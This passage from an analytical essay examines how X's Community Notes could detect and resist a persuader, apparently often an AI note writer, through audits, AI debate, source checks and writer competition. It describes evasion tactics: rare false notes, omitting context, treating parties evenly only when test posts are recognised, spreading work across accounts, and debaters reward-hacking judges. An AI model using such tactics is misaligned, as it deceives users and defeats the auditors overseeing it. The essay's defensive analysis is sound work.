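A persuader can respond to audits by keeping false notes rare. If experts audit 5% of notes at random, a writer with 10 false notes has a 40% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 95% for a writer with 60. Auditing the most widely read notes more often would help. A persuader could also move to questions on which experts disagree. Under X's present rules, an audit that took more than two weeks would come too late to change a note's status, though it could still count against the writer.

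Publishing the results would give raters feedback to learn from. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Raters on X find out whether a note reached Helpful status, which reflects only other raters' opinions. Even with feedback on the correct answers, in one experiment an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time on questions they felt unsure about.

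### Helping raters inspect sources

A platform can also help ordinary raters notice errors before a note appears. Jain and colleagues built an AI assistant that searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested different versions on 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it produced no clear overall gain. A tool for judging notes should therefore probably show the relevant passages and leave the verdict to the rater.

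The quotes had a modest benefit at first, but they made no significant difference in a later round, when the raters had more practice. The version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score now made raters less accurate. Regular Community Notes raters may be more like this practiced group.

A persuader could respond by citing real passages that support each sentence while leaving out important context. To catch this, the tool would need to search for evidence beyond the note's links.

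### Letting raters hear both sides

Li and colleagues suggest that one AI could attack a proposed note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, while another defends it. The rater would then judge between them. Two experiments with human judges support the idea.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies compared a debate between two AIs with advice from a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

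| Experiment | Help given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A misleading note resembles the single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, because nobody argues against it. When that adviser contradicted people who had the right answer, about half of them gave it up. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

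In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 42% of the judges still chose the false statement after a debate. Among people skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, the advantage of debate over a single adviser could have been due to chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which did no better than working alone and significantly worse than showing search results and quotes.

That failure may have occurred because Jain and colleagues used sentences that the AI was unsure about, so neither side had much knowledge to share. Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may therefore help least with breaking news, where reliable evidence is scarce and notes are most urgent.

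Replacing the human judges with AI looks risky. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For human judges, the most accurate method was to combine their votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate as a group did not add to accuracy. The voting method suits Community Notes, where raters already vote separately.

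Debaters can also learn to manipulate the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that training AIs to win debates leads to this by default, unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it in the paper's experiments, but such limits also leave a critic less room to explain subtle errors, so a persuader could make errors that need a long explanation. More capable persuaders may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight methods, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

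A critic should probably concentrate on evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the people who changed their minds mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

The main drawback of debates is the time they take. Each task in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so 50 raters would together spend more than nine hours on one note. A platform could reserve debates for widely seen notes or show them only to a small sample of raters.

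### Giving more weight to what is hard to manipulate

A platform that collects both source checks and raters' approval has to decide how much weight to give each. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models a ranking that adds up several weighted signals. Two producers compete for first place, and each can spend effort on raising any signal, but some signals are harder to manipulate than others. The weights that are best for producers favor these harder signals, because producers then waste less effort on manipulation.

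In the model, the weights that are best for users don't depend on how hard a signal is to manipulate, because both producers find it equally hard and put in the same effort, so their manipulation cancels out. But a persuader may compete with an honest writer who doesn't manipulate anything. Suppose the honest note leads a misleading one by 1 point on both quick approval and source checks. The persuader can put in enough effort to raise the misleading note's quick approval by 1 point or its source-check result by 0.25, and chooses whichever adds more to the note's total score.

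| Weight on quick approval | Weight on source checks | Most the persuader can add | Honest note's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Giving source checks more weight in the ranking protects the honest note, but if they get all the weight, the persuader only has to manipulate source checks. The honest note's lead over the persuader's note is largest when the persuader would gain equally little from manipulating either raters' approval or source checks.

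A platform has to recruit enough people to check sources before it can rely on their checks, because an average of fewer checks has more random error. In the model by Milli and colleagues, users are best served when a signal's weight is proportional to how well the signal reflects value, divided by its variance. If only a tenth as many raters check sources, the variance of the average check is about ten times as large, which would cut its weight to a tenth.

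Raters' quick approvals are plentiful and available early, but a note's tone can influence them. A source check tests whether the cited passage supports the note's claim, so a note can't pass on good phrasing alone. However, the check won't detect when a note leaves out something important.

A platform could ask raters to reconsider a note after a week or two, when journalists or officials may have published more. A note's writer can't control what they publish, so this signal should be the hardest to manipulate. But it would come after most people have seen the post, so it would be more useful for setting the writer's future quota than for deciding whether the note appears. A persuader could also avoid this check by choosing claims that later evidence is unlikely to settle.

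### More axes of disagreement

Adding a second axis of disagreement still relies on ratings but uses more of the information in them. The earlier note about protecting wolves got an i_n of 0.7, even though only rural raters approved of it, because the rural-urban split cut across party lines. A second axis would add g_u × g_n to the predicted rating, where g_u is the rater's position on that axis and g_n is the note's. With rural raters at +0.5, urban raters at −0.5 and the same baseline of 0.2, i_n falls to 0.3 and the note fails.

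But the program would choose whichever second axis best explained the ratings. That axis could reflect a difference in taste, and adding it could then give bland notes a greater advantage. For example, it might separate people who like blunt wording from people who don't. If an accurate, blunt note averages 0.95 with the first group and 0.40 with the second, its i_n is 0.475 and its g_n is 0.55. The note would fail if the limit of 0.5 applied to the new axis too. A misleading note in gentle language that averages 0.70 with both groups would pass, with an i_n of 0.50 and a g_n of 0.

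A platform could test what an axis represents by surveying raters. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish disagreement over policy from dislike of the other party, and mention newer measures such as unwillingness to cooperate across party lines. If an axis predicts raters' answers to questions about these attitudes, it probably reflects a real social division. The platform shouldn't use an axis to decide what gets published if it predicts only which wording raters prefer.

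More axes would also slow publication, because notes would need ratings from more kinds of people, and many notes already receive too few ratings. In the earlier example, a note that only one side had rated scored about 0.36. If those raters also shared a position of +0.5 on a second axis with the same penalty, the note's score would drop to about 0.23. A persuader could still look for a division that none of the axes covers, or use a misconception that every group shares.

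### Auditing everything a writer does

Checking notes one at a time cannot catch the persuader in the twenty-post example, because its notes were all accurate. An auditor has to compare the posts that the writer corrected with those it could have corrected. This comparison is easier to make when the writer is an AI than when it is a volunteer, because X supplies AI writers with feeds of candidate posts. Experts could take a random sample from a writer's feed, identify the misleading posts and count how many from each side the writer corrected.

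The number of posts an auditor must check depends on how subtle the slant is. If a writer corrects 90% of one side's misleading posts and 30% of the other's, checking about ten of these posts from each side would usually reveal the difference. If it corrects 12% and 8%, the auditor would need roughly 900 from each side, and would have to read many more posts to find that many misleading ones. The comparison also would not detect any slant in the feed, which depends on what users flag.

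An auditor could also give an AI writer pairs of test posts that make the same kind of claim about different parties. If the writer proposes notes more often on posts about one party, it has a slant, even if nobody intended it. A persuader that recognized the test could treat the parties evenly during it, so auditors would have to mix test posts with real ones.

An operator could avoid detection more simply by splitting the work between accounts. One account could correct the government's economic claims while another covered its claims about crime, and each would look like a specialist. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that AI writers may run several accounts and change their behavior over time. X's published code lists the accounts its own AI writer has used. Requiring every developer to disclose such accounts would let auditors examine an operator's whole output, although a dishonest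 developer could leave some out.

An honest writer may specialize, so a lopsided record doesn't prove bad intent. The platform could ask other writers to cover the neglected posts, which would fix the imbalance without punishing anyone.

### Competition among writers

Independent writers can correct posts that a selective writer ignores. Li and colleagues proposed an open system partly so that many developers could compete. X has built such a system, but few developers take part, and only 19 AI accounts were still active in June 2026. When X's Community Writer and another AI both wrote about a post, the Community Writer wrote first 95% of the time, not counting deleted notes.

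Other AI writers also compete mostly over the same posts. About 95% of their notes were on posts from the two smallest feeds, which contain up to about 2,700 posts a day. The largest feed contains more than 24,000, and a writer can use it only after earning at least 100 more Helpful notes than rejected ones within 90 days. If the Community Writer neglected some posts that appear only in the larger feeds, human volunteers would be the main safeguard. Volunteers do cover posts that AI writers don't, since 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI-written proposal. X could increase competition by reserving part of each writer's quota for posts that nobody else has addressed.

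Adding note writers would help less if they all used the same model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that combined different models and personas, but slightly lowered it in panels built from a single model. Note writers built on different models might likewise catch more of one another's mistakes. But as long as their quotas depend on raters' approval, they all gain from phrasing that makes a weak claim sound well supported. Basing part of each quota on audited accuracy would give them a reason to compete on accuracy too.
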